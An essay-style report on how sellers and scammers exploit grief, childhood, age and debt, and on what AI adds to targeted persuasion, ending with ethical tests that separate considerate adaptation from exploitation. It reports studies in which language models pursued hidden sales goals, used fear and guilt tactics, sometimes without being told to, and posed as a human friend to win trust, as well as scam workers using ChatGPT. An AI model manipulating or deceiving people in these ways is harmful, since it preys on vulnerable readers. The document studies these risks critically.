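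Funerals are the best-documented case of sellers exploiting grief. Families buy them rarely and in a hurry, often after the funeral director has collected the body. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2020 that distressed customers seldom compare prices, which leaves funeral directors with little reason to compete on price. A seller can exploit this by presenting the expensive coffin as a measure of love, or by mentioning the cheapest one only when asked. In the United States, FTC staff phoned more than 250 funeral homes and in 2024 sent warnings to 39 of them, mostly for refusing to give prices or quoting inconsistent ones.

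In *The Effect of State Funeral Regulations on Cremation Rates* (2002), Harrington and Krynski looked for signs that funeral directors steer families toward burial. Some American states require funeral directors to train as embalmers, which gives them a reason to prefer burials to cheaper cremations. The economists estimated that these rules reduced cremations by about 16 percent. They took this as evidence that directors influence what families choose, although states with these rules may differ from other states in ways they didn't account for.

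Obituaries help fraudsters because they name the survivors and often the funeral home and the date of the service, and a few such details are enough to make a false message believable. The con man in the 1973 film *Paper Moon* reads them to find widows, then delivers Bibles that their husbands supposedly ordered. The FTC has warned of a modern version in which a caller poses as the funeral home and threatens to cancel the service unless the family pays more immediately.

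Mediums have charged for contact with the dead for centuries, and newer services such as Project December charge people to chat with an AI imitation of someone they have lost. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a woman whose simulated grandmother starts recommending a food delivery company. Real companies have an incentive to send such messages. One that sells subscriptions, for example, also has to write to customers who let them lapse, and a reminder in the dead person's voice would use the customer's grief to collect a fee.

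Some mourners value these services. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou et al., 2023) reports interviews with ten people who had used chatbots while grieving and generally found them helpful. Interviews with ten volunteers cannot show how chatbots affect mourners in general, or those who found the experience upsetting and declined to be interviewed.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied a sales message to bereaved people and measured what they bought, perhaps because few ethics committees would approve one. Keith Anderson's *Consumer Fraud in the United States, 2011* (2013), which analysed an FTC survey, found that people who had recently been through a serious misfortune were considerably more likely to report being defrauded. But the survey grouped bereavement with divorce and job loss, and some victims may have been defrauded before the misfortune. The case for treating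 grief as a vulnerability therefore rests mostly on what is known about grief and on particular abuses, with little measurement of how much more mourners pay or how often they fall for scams.

### Children and teenagers

Young children may not realise that anyone is trying to sell them something. Carter, Patterson and colleagues showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian schoolchildren aged 4 to 12 for *Children's Understanding of the Selling versus Persuasive Intent of Junk Food Advertising* (2011). Most children could explain that the commercial was meant to sell food by the age of seven or eight, and 90 percent could by eleven or twelve. But only 40 percent of the oldest group understood that it was also meant to change what they thought and wanted. A child can know that a toy company wants to sell a toy without suspecting that the company made it look bigger to help sell it.

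Even children who understand advertising may not be protected from it. In *Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects* (2011), Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues argued that this knowledge helps only if the child thinks of it at the right moment and can then resist the desire for the product. Both are hard while the child is enjoying a joke from a favourite cartoon character. Questionnaires can therefore overstate children's defences, because a researcher's questions make children suspicious in a way that advertisements are designed to avoid.

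Boyland, Nolan and colleagues combined experiments on food advertising in *Advertising as a Cue to Consume* (2016). In a typical experiment, researchers show some children food advertisements and others non-food advertisements, then measure how much each child eats. Children ate more after seeing food advertisements, with a moderate average effect of 0.56 standard deviations and a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.94. This happened even though many of the children were old enough to know what an advertisement was. The studies of adults found no effect. The experiments measured eating shortly after exposure, mostly to television, so they cannot show how months of messages on a phone would affect eating.

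Teenagers understand selling much better, but many care intensely about what other people their age think. Sherman, Payton and colleagues tested this in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016) by showing 32 teenagers photographs from a mock version of Instagram, each with a made-up number of likes. The teenagers were more likely to like a picture that appeared popular, even if it showed smoking or drinking, and popular pictures produced more activity in brain regions involved in reward. An advertiser can use the same tendency by suggesting that everyone in the reader's year already owns the product, or that people are laughing at those who don't, which may make readers fear being the odd one out even if they recognise the sales pitch.

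Teenagers' concern for status can also make them harder to persuade. *A Values-Alignment Intervention Protects Adolescents from the Effects of Food Marketing* (2019), by Bryan, Yeager and Hinojosa, reports an experiment that taught some pupils to see junk food marketing as an attempt by adults to control them. Teenagers already know that advertisements are meant to sell things, but this lesson gave them a reason to resent the marketing. Boys who had the lesson made healthier choices in the school cafeteria for at least three months, although girls' choices did not clearly improve.

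In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that two of Facebook's Australian executives had written for a large bank. It described how Facebook could work out from young people's posts and photographs when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "worthless", or needed a confidence boost. The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

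Facebook replied that the article was misleading and that the company offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. Facebook also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review. The document does not prove that any insecure teenager received an advertisement because of it. But whoever wrote it evidently thought a bank would want to know when teenagers felt worthless, and that information could obviously be used to time messages. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later alleged in *Careless People* (2025) that the company had helped advertisers reach teenage girls with beauty products after the girls deleted selfies. Meta, Facebook's owner,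 disputes the book's account.

### How much a person's age reveals

Critics of special protection for older people argue that age is a poor proxy for vulnerability, and much of the evidence supports them. Emma Fletcher of the FTC reported in a 2025 presentation, *FTC Data Insights*, that Americans aged 18 to 59 were more likely than older people to report losing money to fraud. Older people may be better at spotting scams, or they may just be more willing to report failed ones, according to the FTC's analysis in The Active Age's *Scams against older adults have quadrupled since 2020*. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) describes a survey in which 41 percent of people aged 50 and over said they had lost money to fraud at some point, compared with 38 percent of all adults. That difference is small, given how many more years the older group has been exposed to fraud.

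Experiments disagree on whether older people are more vulnerable to scams, and a review by Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), *Age differences in trust and fraud*, found no consensus. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, showed five scam offers to 210 adults and found that older people were no more willing to respond than younger ones. The participants came from an online research panel, so the older ones may have been unusually comfortable online. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues point out that studies that send fake phishing emails to people's own inboxes have consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory tests give mixed results. This may be partly because researchers tell laboratory participants to look for fraud.

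Age is a better guide to how much a person stands to lose. Americans aged 80 and over who lost money to fraud in 2024 reported a median loss of more than $1,600, the highest of any age group, according to the FTC. Older people have more savings on average, according to Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026). Retired people also have little chance to earn the money back. The 6 percent of older fraud victims who reported losing $100,000 or more in 2025 accounted for 70 percent of the money their age group lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

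Age is a much better guide to vulnerability in young children than in older people. Nearly all four-year-olds lack an understanding of advertising that nearly all adults have, while most 75-year-olds can judge an offer well. Age is a less reliable guide for teenagers, since a confident 14-year-old may resist a status appeal that works on an anxious 19-year-old student.

A sender can identify people who are easy to persuade more reliably from how they responded to earlier mail than from their age. According to the Department of Justice, Runner and his associates rented and traded mailing lists with people running other mail frauds. The people on these lists had probably already sent money to a stranger who wrote to them.

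## What AI adds to targeted persuasion

Patrice Runner mass-produced letters that looked personal, because writing a separate one to each of 1.3 million people would have taken a huge number of writers. A language model could write a separate letter to each person from a list of names and details, in the reader's language, and answer the replies. This clearly makes persuasion cheaper, but the experimental evidence is less clear on whether it makes each message more effective.

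### Advertisements for an invented phone

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared ads written by people and by AI in two experiments. For the first, they asked GPT-3.5, already an old model, for two one-line phone ads, one for people high in openness (a taste for new ideas) and one for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). They took two equivalent human-written ads from earlier research. Then 400 American online workers each rated one ad, picked a favourite from all four, and filled in a personality questionnaire.

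The openness ad worked as intended. People high in openness rated their likelihood of buying at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI's version, compared with 3.69 among everyone else. But people high in neuroticism rated theirs lower than everyone else after seeing the neuroticism ad, at 3.77 compared with 4.15, though this difference may be due to chance. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become wary when an ad touches on their anxieties. Overall, the AI's ads effectively tied, with 51 percent of the choices.

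In the second experiment, 800 people each chose between an ad made by people and one made by AI, this time with pictures. Both ads in a pair used the same general principle of persuasion, and newer models wrote the AI's text. Participants preferred the AI's ad 59 percent of the time. Its lead was largest when the ads cited experts (63 percent) or the phone's popularity (62.5 percent), and it disappeared when they claimed the offer was scarce (51.5 percent). Participants' comments suggested that they distrusted urgent appeals, whether a person or AI wrote them.

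The second experiment used so few ads that one good picture could have swayed the result. Also, someone who prefers an ad for a phone may still not buy the phone.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short appeals for cancer charities and could keep ten cents of real money or give some of it away. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the average AI appeal received 14.2 percent of the money and the average human appeal 12.7 percent. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 percent. The human writers were students with training in behavioural science in the first experiment and members of the public in the second, so neither experiment compared AI with professional fundraisers.

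*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines studies that directly compare AI with human persuaders and finds almost no average advantage for AI. The difference is 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of AI. The average probably includes many models weaker than today's, but rough equality is still a better starting assumption than superhuman persuasion.

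### Cost and fluency

AI-written messages that are as good as human-written ones but cost much less can change what senders do. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, or word fragments. A 150-word email takes about 200 tokens, so ten thousand different versions would cost about $20.

A sender also has to find out which versions work. Jones and Bergen point out that companies could use clicks and similar responses to improve a model's messages quickly. But if one version gets replies from 1 percent of readers and another from 1.2 percent, the sender has to send each version to roughly 43,000 readers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Generating many versions is therefore most useful to senders with very large mailing lists, such as bookmakers and national lenders. A local debt charity could generate just as many but would have too few readers to tell which worked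 best.

Such testing can also produce an exploitative message that nobody asked for. If a lender keeps whichever version brings in the most applications, it may end up with the one that works best on people who cannot afford the loan, and it could not tell this from the number of applications alone.

The best evidence on fluency comes from organised crime. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. These operations befriend or court strangers by text message for weeks, then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in rough drafts and asked for a particular tone, such as an upper-class professional's. They also had it translate messages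 into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and draft replies based on the conversation so far.

Clumsy wording used to expose some frauds, but a worker who speaks no Portuguese can now use AI to write to a widow in Lisbon without the mistakes that might have warned her. The interviews show that scammers find this useful, but not how much more money it brings them.

### Tailoring to the reader

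Two papers from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about tailoring, and both are now dated because they tested models that developers have since replaced. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to readers' psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political details about participants in a trial of 8,587 people. GPT-4's messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than a good generic one.

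Matz and colleagues tailored messages to readers' traits and values, while the other team used age, sex and party, which may not predict well which argument will persuade a reader. Matz's team also relied partly on readers' ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can find a message well suited to them without changing their minds.

A third result from that year has probably had more attention than the other two. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online exchanges. When GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 82 percent higher than in debates between two people. This figure combines the effect of the six facts with the effect of debating an AI, though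 people often cite it as the effect of personalisation. Without the facts, the odds were 21 percent higher than in debates between two people, a difference that could be chance. If both estimates are right, the facts alone raised the odds by about half, but even the 82 percent is very uncertain (26 to 161 percent).

Later work has mostly supported the sceptics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Personalisation had a small effect compared with training a model to persuade or prompting it to include many facts in its argument.

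Caffier and colleagues also tested appeals tailored to readers' age, sex, politics and religiosity. These raised no more money than generic appeals in the first experiment, but raised more in the second (13.7 percent of the ten cents, compared with 11.1). In both experiments, readers found AI appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person less persuasive than generic ones. A sender with bad data about its audience may therefore do worse than one who doesn't tailor at all.

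In a trial of 835 people, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised political texts by GPT-4 shifted readers' views no more than a neutral text did. This is weaker evidence against tailoring than it seems, because the trial had no generic text by GPT-4 for comparison and so cannot show whether the tailoring or the arguments failed.

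These experiments all tailored messages to fairly stable facts about a person. A bookmaker can know something more useful, such as that a man lost £200 an hour ago. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In this small experiment, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received these readings, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

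The chatbot always received the readings together with the instructions, so the instructions alone might explain part of the gain. With the readings, it also asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which may have persuaded people regardless of their pulse. Still, the result makes it plausible that tailoring a message to someone's passing state works better than tailoring it to their demographic type. Nobody appears to have tested this with a state such as grief or a craving to gamble.

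### From a message to a conversation

Unlike a letter, a model can also hold a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with AI changed political opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a written message from the same model did. Familiarity may matter too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them.

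The largest experiments on money and health come from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In half of these conversations the researchers instructed it not to deceive, and in the other half they instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency.

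| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested some of a small bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching cover only people who first preferred the other option. In finance, the conversation changed many more minds than the cards did, and telling the model to manipulate added little. In health, the model did better than the cards only when told to manipulate, and even then it did not clearly get people to give up more money. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the health cards were unusually convincing. Participants also found the model repetitive on health.

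The researchers checked for manipulative tactics in a parallel set of conversations about public policy. The model used at least one such tactic in 30 percent of its replies when told to use them and in 9 percent when given only a goal. A business that asks only for sales may therefore get some manipulation too. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. They may backfire, or the model may have used them with people who were already resisting.

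The study compared the model with cards, so the results don't show that it would outsell a person. Some participants may have switched funds because the conversation helped them understand the choice. But a sales chatbot can evidently get people to move their money without being told to manipulate them.

Unlike a letter, a conversation requires someone who wants to talk. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes research on election campaigns which found that chatbots persuaded people about as well as video advertisements, but that getting voters to use one was expensive. Lonely people may need less encouragement to start talking to a chatbot.

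### A week of friendly messages

Romance scammers look for vulnerable people. According to insiders, workers ask early on about a stranger's job, family and daily routine. They drop anyone who seems poor or doubtful and keep those who seem well off, lonely and eager to reply. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did this screening and the weeks of friendly chat that followed, all by text. Then senior staff took over to ask for money.

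To test whether a model could befriend people as a scammer would, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly from a university, for what they said was a study of online relationships. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, unaware that one was an AI. Both partners followed a trust-building plan the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

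Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) installed the app at the AI's request and about four (18 percent) at the human's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

The size of the gap is unreliable. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas scammers have months of practice. Volunteers were also only asked to install a free app, which is far easier than handing over savings. The experiment does show that a model can pass for a friend for a week and then persuade someone to do it a favour.

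Insiders said scams were not yet fully automated, mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. If that changes, scammers would have less reason to drop people with little money, since talking to them would cost almost nothing.

### From general samples to vulnerable people

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were ordinary adults recruited online or at universities, and they had little at stake beyond a changed opinion, a few cents or some space on a phone. None of the researchers tried to recruit people who were addicted, bereaved or cognitively impaired. The trial in which 108 older volunteers received AI-written phishing emails came closer to testing a vulnerable group, but it had no human-written emails for comparison.

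The effect on vulnerable people could be larger. Gressel and colleagues argue that if a model can fool people who are comfortable online, others may be in more danger. The effect could also be smaller. The worriers, if anything, liked the phone ad aimed at them less than other people did. Results in the DeepMind experiments usually differed between India and the two Western countries, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from healthy adults to people with dementia.

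A message can harm one audience more than another even if it persuades both equally. Suppose that in each audience, it gets two more readers in every hundred to take out an expensive loan. Borrowers with savings will probably repay the loan and regret the interest, but those already behind on the rent may lose their homes.

A direct test would send AI-written free-bet offers to a random half of a group of recovering gamblers and count the bets. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research ethics. It requires informed consent and extra protection for people less able to decide for themselves. Someone with dementia may be unable to consent at all. Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth afterwards, but doing so would not reverse a relapse into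 gambling.

The safeguards that make an experiment acceptable also affect who takes part. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, monitored the chats for signs of it, and ended the experiment after a week to limit emotional attachment. These precautions were right, but they probably excluded some of the people scammers would most want to target.

Indirect evidence fills part of the gap. The Australian opt-out trial suggests that people with gambling problems respond to messages from human marketers, and models write about as persuasively as people do. So it is reasonable to expect AI-written messages to work on them about as well as human-written ones, and to arrive more often because they cost less. This evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that AI has special power over vulnerable people.

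Researchers could also learn more from the trials they already run. Akbulut and colleagues asked their finance participants standard questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk. Comparing people who got these wrong with people who got them right would show whether the model influenced the less knowledgeable group more. Participants simulated by a second model are a poorer substitute, because the model under test used manipulative tactics in 64 percent of its replies to them, about twice the rate with real people.

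The most promising way to study how AI persuades vulnerable people is to test messages that help them. A debt charity that wants tenants to call its advice line could send some of them a text written by its staff, others a generic text written by a model, and others a text the model had tailored to their circumstances. Comparing the number of calls from each group would show how much AI and tailoring add for people who are actually in debt, without putting any of them at risk of a bad loan. The result would not apply exactly to exploitative messages, because a tenant who can be persuaded to ask for free advice might still turn down a lender.

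## Telling considerate adaptation from exploitation

The lender and the debt charity both chose their readers for being behind on the rent. So choosing people for their difficulties, or writing differently to them, does not by itself make a message exploitative. A sender who ignored those difficulties would sometimes treat people worse.

### Adaptation that senders owe their readers

A bank that prints all its letters in small type treats its customers alike, but those with failing eyesight cannot read them. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains what such customers need in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021). It defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm takes too little care. It lists four drivers of vulnerability: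 health (including addiction and cognitive disability), life events (such as bereavement or losing a job), low resilience (too little money or emotional strength to absorb a shock) and low capability (poor literacy, numeracy or digital skills, or little confidence with money).

By this measure, 46 percent of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53 percent did by October, after the pandemic had begun. The FCA treats these characteristics as signs of higher risk and accepts that many people who have them will not be harmed.

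Much of what the FCA wants from firms is adaptation. In *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), it approvingly describes firms that checked letters for readability and gave all bereavement cases to one specialist team. Among adults with difficulties under all four drivers of vulnerability, at least 51 percent said their health made telephone customer service confusing and difficult, compared with 3 percent of adults with none. The FCA also requires "appropriate friction", meaning steps that marketers usually try to remove but that give customers a chance to understand and weigh their options before committing.

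In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a man who had stopped working because of serious illness asked a company about equity release, which lets homeowners borrow against the value of their house. The company passed him to a specialist team, which explained the options for someone in his situation. He felt no pressure, thought it over and decided against it.

Adaptation can also make useful messages work better. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined 57 studies of printed health advice, covering about 58,000 people. Advice tailored to the individual changed behaviour slightly more than the alternatives, with a correlation of 0.074, or roughly the difference between 46 and 54 readers in a hundred changing a habit.

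Sometimes the considerate way to adapt a message is not to send it. In 2019 the British florist Bloom & Wild let customers opt out of its Mother's Day emails, and almost 18,000 did. Other retailers copied the idea. People whose mother or child has died can avoid an unwelcome reminder, and everyone else still gets the offer. But the email offering the opt-out also has to mention Mother's Day, and customers may receive one from every shop they use.

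The florist also has a list of people who probably find the day painful, which would be valuable to a fraudulent psychic. Similarly, the FCA found some banks using AI to spot customers who might be vulnerable, and a less scrupulous firm could use the same system to choose its targets. *The Paradoxical Relationship between Marketing and Vulnerability* (Shultz and Holbrook, 2009) observes that marketing both reduces and increases consumers' vulnerability.

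### Rival accounts of the wrong

The main theories differ over what makes it unfair to take advantage of someone.

Robert Goodin thought exploitation was wrong because the exploiter fails to protect someone in their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) quotes his definition, "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". He thought the duty to hold back was the same whatever had made the person vulnerable. On his view, a lender owes as much restraint to a tenant who gambled away the rent as to one who lost her job.

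Benjamin Ferguson objects in *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) that a duty to go easy on people in trouble, however they got there, creates a moral hazard, because they can take risks and leave others with part of the loss. The objection has some force against a duty to lend cheaply to anyone in need, but much less against a duty to leave people alone at their worst moments, because that protection gives no one a reason to risk dementia.

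Alan Wertheimer looked at the terms of the deal instead. In his view, exploitation can leave both sides better off. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water gains from the purchase, because she would otherwise have died, but she gains less than she would on fair terms. Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if both sides knew the relevant facts and neither was under undue pressure. Splitting the benefit equally wouldn't work as the standard, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she already gets 99.9 percent of the benefit and would count as exploiting the seller.

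John Locke had reached a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge a famine-stricken port the going rate for corn, even if it was much higher than elsewhere, as long as the buyers could afford it. But a merchant who usually sold anchors for 100 pounds could not justly charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The mason who charges a new widow double for a headstone is acting like the anchor seller.

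Wertheimer's account is harder to apply to the free-bet offer. A compulsive gambler gets the same odds as someone who bets for fun, so nothing is wrong with the price. Wertheimer did add that a fair price takes no special unfair advantage of the other person's decision-making capacity, which could cover addiction. But the objection would then depend on the gambler's impaired capacity and no longer on the market price.

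George Brenkert applied the idea of unfair advantage to advertising in *Marketing and the Vulnerable* (1998). His "specially vulnerable" customers are more open to harm than other adults because of physical, cognitive, motivational or social weaknesses largely outside their control, such as allergies, senility, grief or poverty. He held that companies may sell to these people but may not use their weaknesses to make the sale, which would be unfair even if it caused no harm.

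Palmer and Hedberg, in *The ethics of marketing to vulnerable populations*, reply that it is often fine to profit from something a customer cannot help, as a shop for unusually tall men does. They also describe a saleswoman who offers an elderly woman a panic button and quotes accurate statistics about the dangers of injury at her age. The saleswoman uses the woman's frailty to sell the product, yet she seems to do nothing wrong. Palmer and Hedberg conclude that deception, manipulation and price gouging are wrong whoever the customer is, and that vulnerable people are just more exposed to them.

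The panic button defeats a literal reading of Brenkert's rule, but that sale differs from the mason's. The button addresses the woman's frailty, and she can still weigh the statistics clearly. The mason's extra profit depends on grief making the widow less likely to call another mason, since grief doesn't make her need a more expensive stone. Brenkert's phrase "take advantage of" covers both sales, and most of Palmer and Hedberg's examples against him involve weaknesses that create a need. They also concede that tactics acceptable with ordinary customers may deceive or manipulate specially vulnerable ones. For someone writing an advertisement, this concession brings them close to Brenkert.

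The public seems to care about both the product and the audience. Smith and Cooper-Martin (1997), in *Ethics and Target Marketing*, found that people were uneasy about targeting even when the products were not "sin" products such as cigarettes, and more uneasy when the targets seemed more vulnerable. This suggests that most people don't consider a harmless product a complete defence, though public disapproval doesn't prove that a practice is wrong.

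In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat hidden influence as the central problem. They define manipulation as covertly subverting another person's power to decide. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators do this by targeting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their examples include advertisements aimed at teenagers who feel worthless, though Facebook denies having offered such targeting. Their definition explains why secret selection matters, since people cannot guard against a motive they don't know about. But it leaves out the gambler who sees through a free-bet offer and still bets, whereas on Goodin's account the bookmaker has exploited him.

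The accounts also differ on whether an exploiter has to know that he is wronging someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ferguson thinks an exploiter must believe that his gains wrong the other person, or at least be at fault for not believing it. Under this condition, a lender whose automated testing happens to favour the text that works best on people who cannot repay cannot excuse itself by failing to check whom the text works on.

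### Four working tests

None of these accounts covers every case, but together they suggest four questions that a person or a model can ask about a draft.

One test is whether the writer uses the reader's vulnerability to help her understand the offer or to lower her resistance to it. The panic button and headstone examples differ in this way. One way to check is to imagine deleting a feature of the message and ask what the reader would lose. The elderly woman would know less about her risk without the injury statistics, whereas a borrower would lose only a reason to hurry if a countdown clock were removed.

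One test is whether the reader comes out ahead by her own considered standards, meaning those she would hold on reflection. These may differ both from her impulse when she reads the message and from the writer's idea of what is good for her. Her outcome should also be compared with the fair offers open to her, because almost any deal looks good to someone who would otherwise die in the desert. Allcott and his co-authors found evidence of considered standards among payday loan customers, who would have given up money for an incentive to stay out of debt.

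One test is whether the appeal would still work if the message told readers why the sender chose them. A hospital can tell a patient that it is offering a flu jab because they have asthma. A mason selling headstones could hardly tell a widow that it wrote on the ninth day of her bereavement because few widows have called a competitor by then. In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission similarly uses transparency to help distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation.

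Another test is whether the reader can easily pause, consult someone and withdraw. Valdman (2009) argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. An easy way out makes that harder, but it has to suit the reader. A right to cancel within fourteen days does little for a man who has forgotten that he signed anything. He may need a letter that encourages him to show it to his daughter.

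A failed test is evidence of exploitation but does not prove it. It should count for more when the reader could lose her home than when she could lose a few dollars.

### The lender's text and the charity's text

The lender asked for a text message that would get tenants to apply for loans. Suppose the model writes one with the common features of loan advertisements, and the charity's text is a plain invitation to call.

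| Feature | Lender | Debt charity |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing these tenants | People short of rent will accept costly credit | Advice may keep them out of court |
| Mention of the rent | Focuses them on this month's bill | Says what the call is about |
| Time pressure | Offer ends tonight | The landlord may soon go to court |
| Price | Monthly payment, no total | Free |
| Next step | An application, with money tomorrow | A phone call that commits them to nothing |

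Both texts mention the rent, and they might do so in the same words. In the charity's text, the mention helps a tenant see that the service is for her. In the lender's, it draws her attention to the one problem the loan solves, while the missing total keeps her from seeing the problem the loan creates. The understanding test therefore has to be applied to the whole message.

The time pressure also differs. The landlord's court claim will go ahead whether or not the charity mentions it, so mentioning it helps the tenant plan. The lender invented its deadline and could withdraw it tomorrow without losing anything. A charity that exaggerated how soon the court would act would also fail the understanding test, because that urgency would be invented too.

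The charity can openly disclose that it contacts people who have fallen behind because early advice helps. The lender could also disclose that it contacts people in arrears, but adding that such people seldom compare prices would make its message less persuasive. A tenant can end a call with an adviser by hanging up, but once she has spent the loan on rent, she can cancel it only if she finds the money to repay it.

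The gain test is the hardest to apply to the loan, because the answer depends on the tenant. Suppose she owes £1,000 and borrows it for a year at 3 percent a month, repaying about £1,205. If she fell behind because an employer paid her late, she has kept her home for £205 and may consider that a good deal. If her rent is more than she can afford, she now has to find another £100 a month and will probably miss the rent again. The lender sends the same text in either case. A lender that checks whether applicants can afford the repayments will turn away many tenants in the second situation, while one that makes its money from renewals has a reason to lend to them.

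A model could rewrite the lender's text to pass most of the tests. It could state the total cost, drop the deadline, and say that some landlords accept repayment plans and that free debt advice exists. Some tenants who read that version would still borrow, but with better reasons. Rewording the text doesn't change where the lender's profit comes from, though. If the loan is predatory, the improved text honestly advertises a product that most of its buyers will regret.

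A free advice line doesn't prove good intentions either. British firms known as debt packagers used to offer free advice to people in debt and earn a commission when those people entered certain repayment schemes, whether or not the schemes suited them. A request from such a firm could have looked exactly like the charity's. The regulator banned the commissions in 2023.

### Frightening smokers

Health campaigns deliberately frighten people who are addicted. In the English trial Start2quit, Gilbert, Sutton and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 4,384 smokers to receive either a standard letter about the local stop-smoking service or a personal one. The personal letter used smokers' medical records to describe their own risk of serious illness if they kept smoking, and invited them to a taster session. Of those sent the personal letter, 17.4 percent went to the service, compared with 9.0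 percent of those sent the standard one. More of them had also stopped smoking six months later. The trial cannot separate the effect of the frightening letter from that of the taster session.

The fear that a letter like this produces matches a real danger, and the smoker learns something true about his own body. Both points count in its favor on the understanding test, even though it uses private knowledge of his addiction to frighten him. He can also throw the letter away. Most smokers say they would like to stop, which is decent evidence that they gain by their own standards.

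A fear appeal is much harder to justify when it gives people no way to act on the fear. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined experiments on about 27,000 people in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that fear appeals worked moderately well on average, and better when they told people what they could do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded in *Threatening Communication* (2013) that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The reviews disagree about how often fear works, but both suggest that a message that only frightens smokers distresses them with less benefit than one that also shows them how to quit.

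### Asking the newly bereaved for a bequest

A hospice that cared for a man in his last weeks may want to ask his widow to leave it money in her will. Wertheimer's approach gives little help here, because a gift has no market price. The widow loses nothing during her lifetime, she can change her will whenever she likes, and leaving money to the people who nursed her husband may mean a great deal to her. The hospice can also tell her exactly why it is writing.

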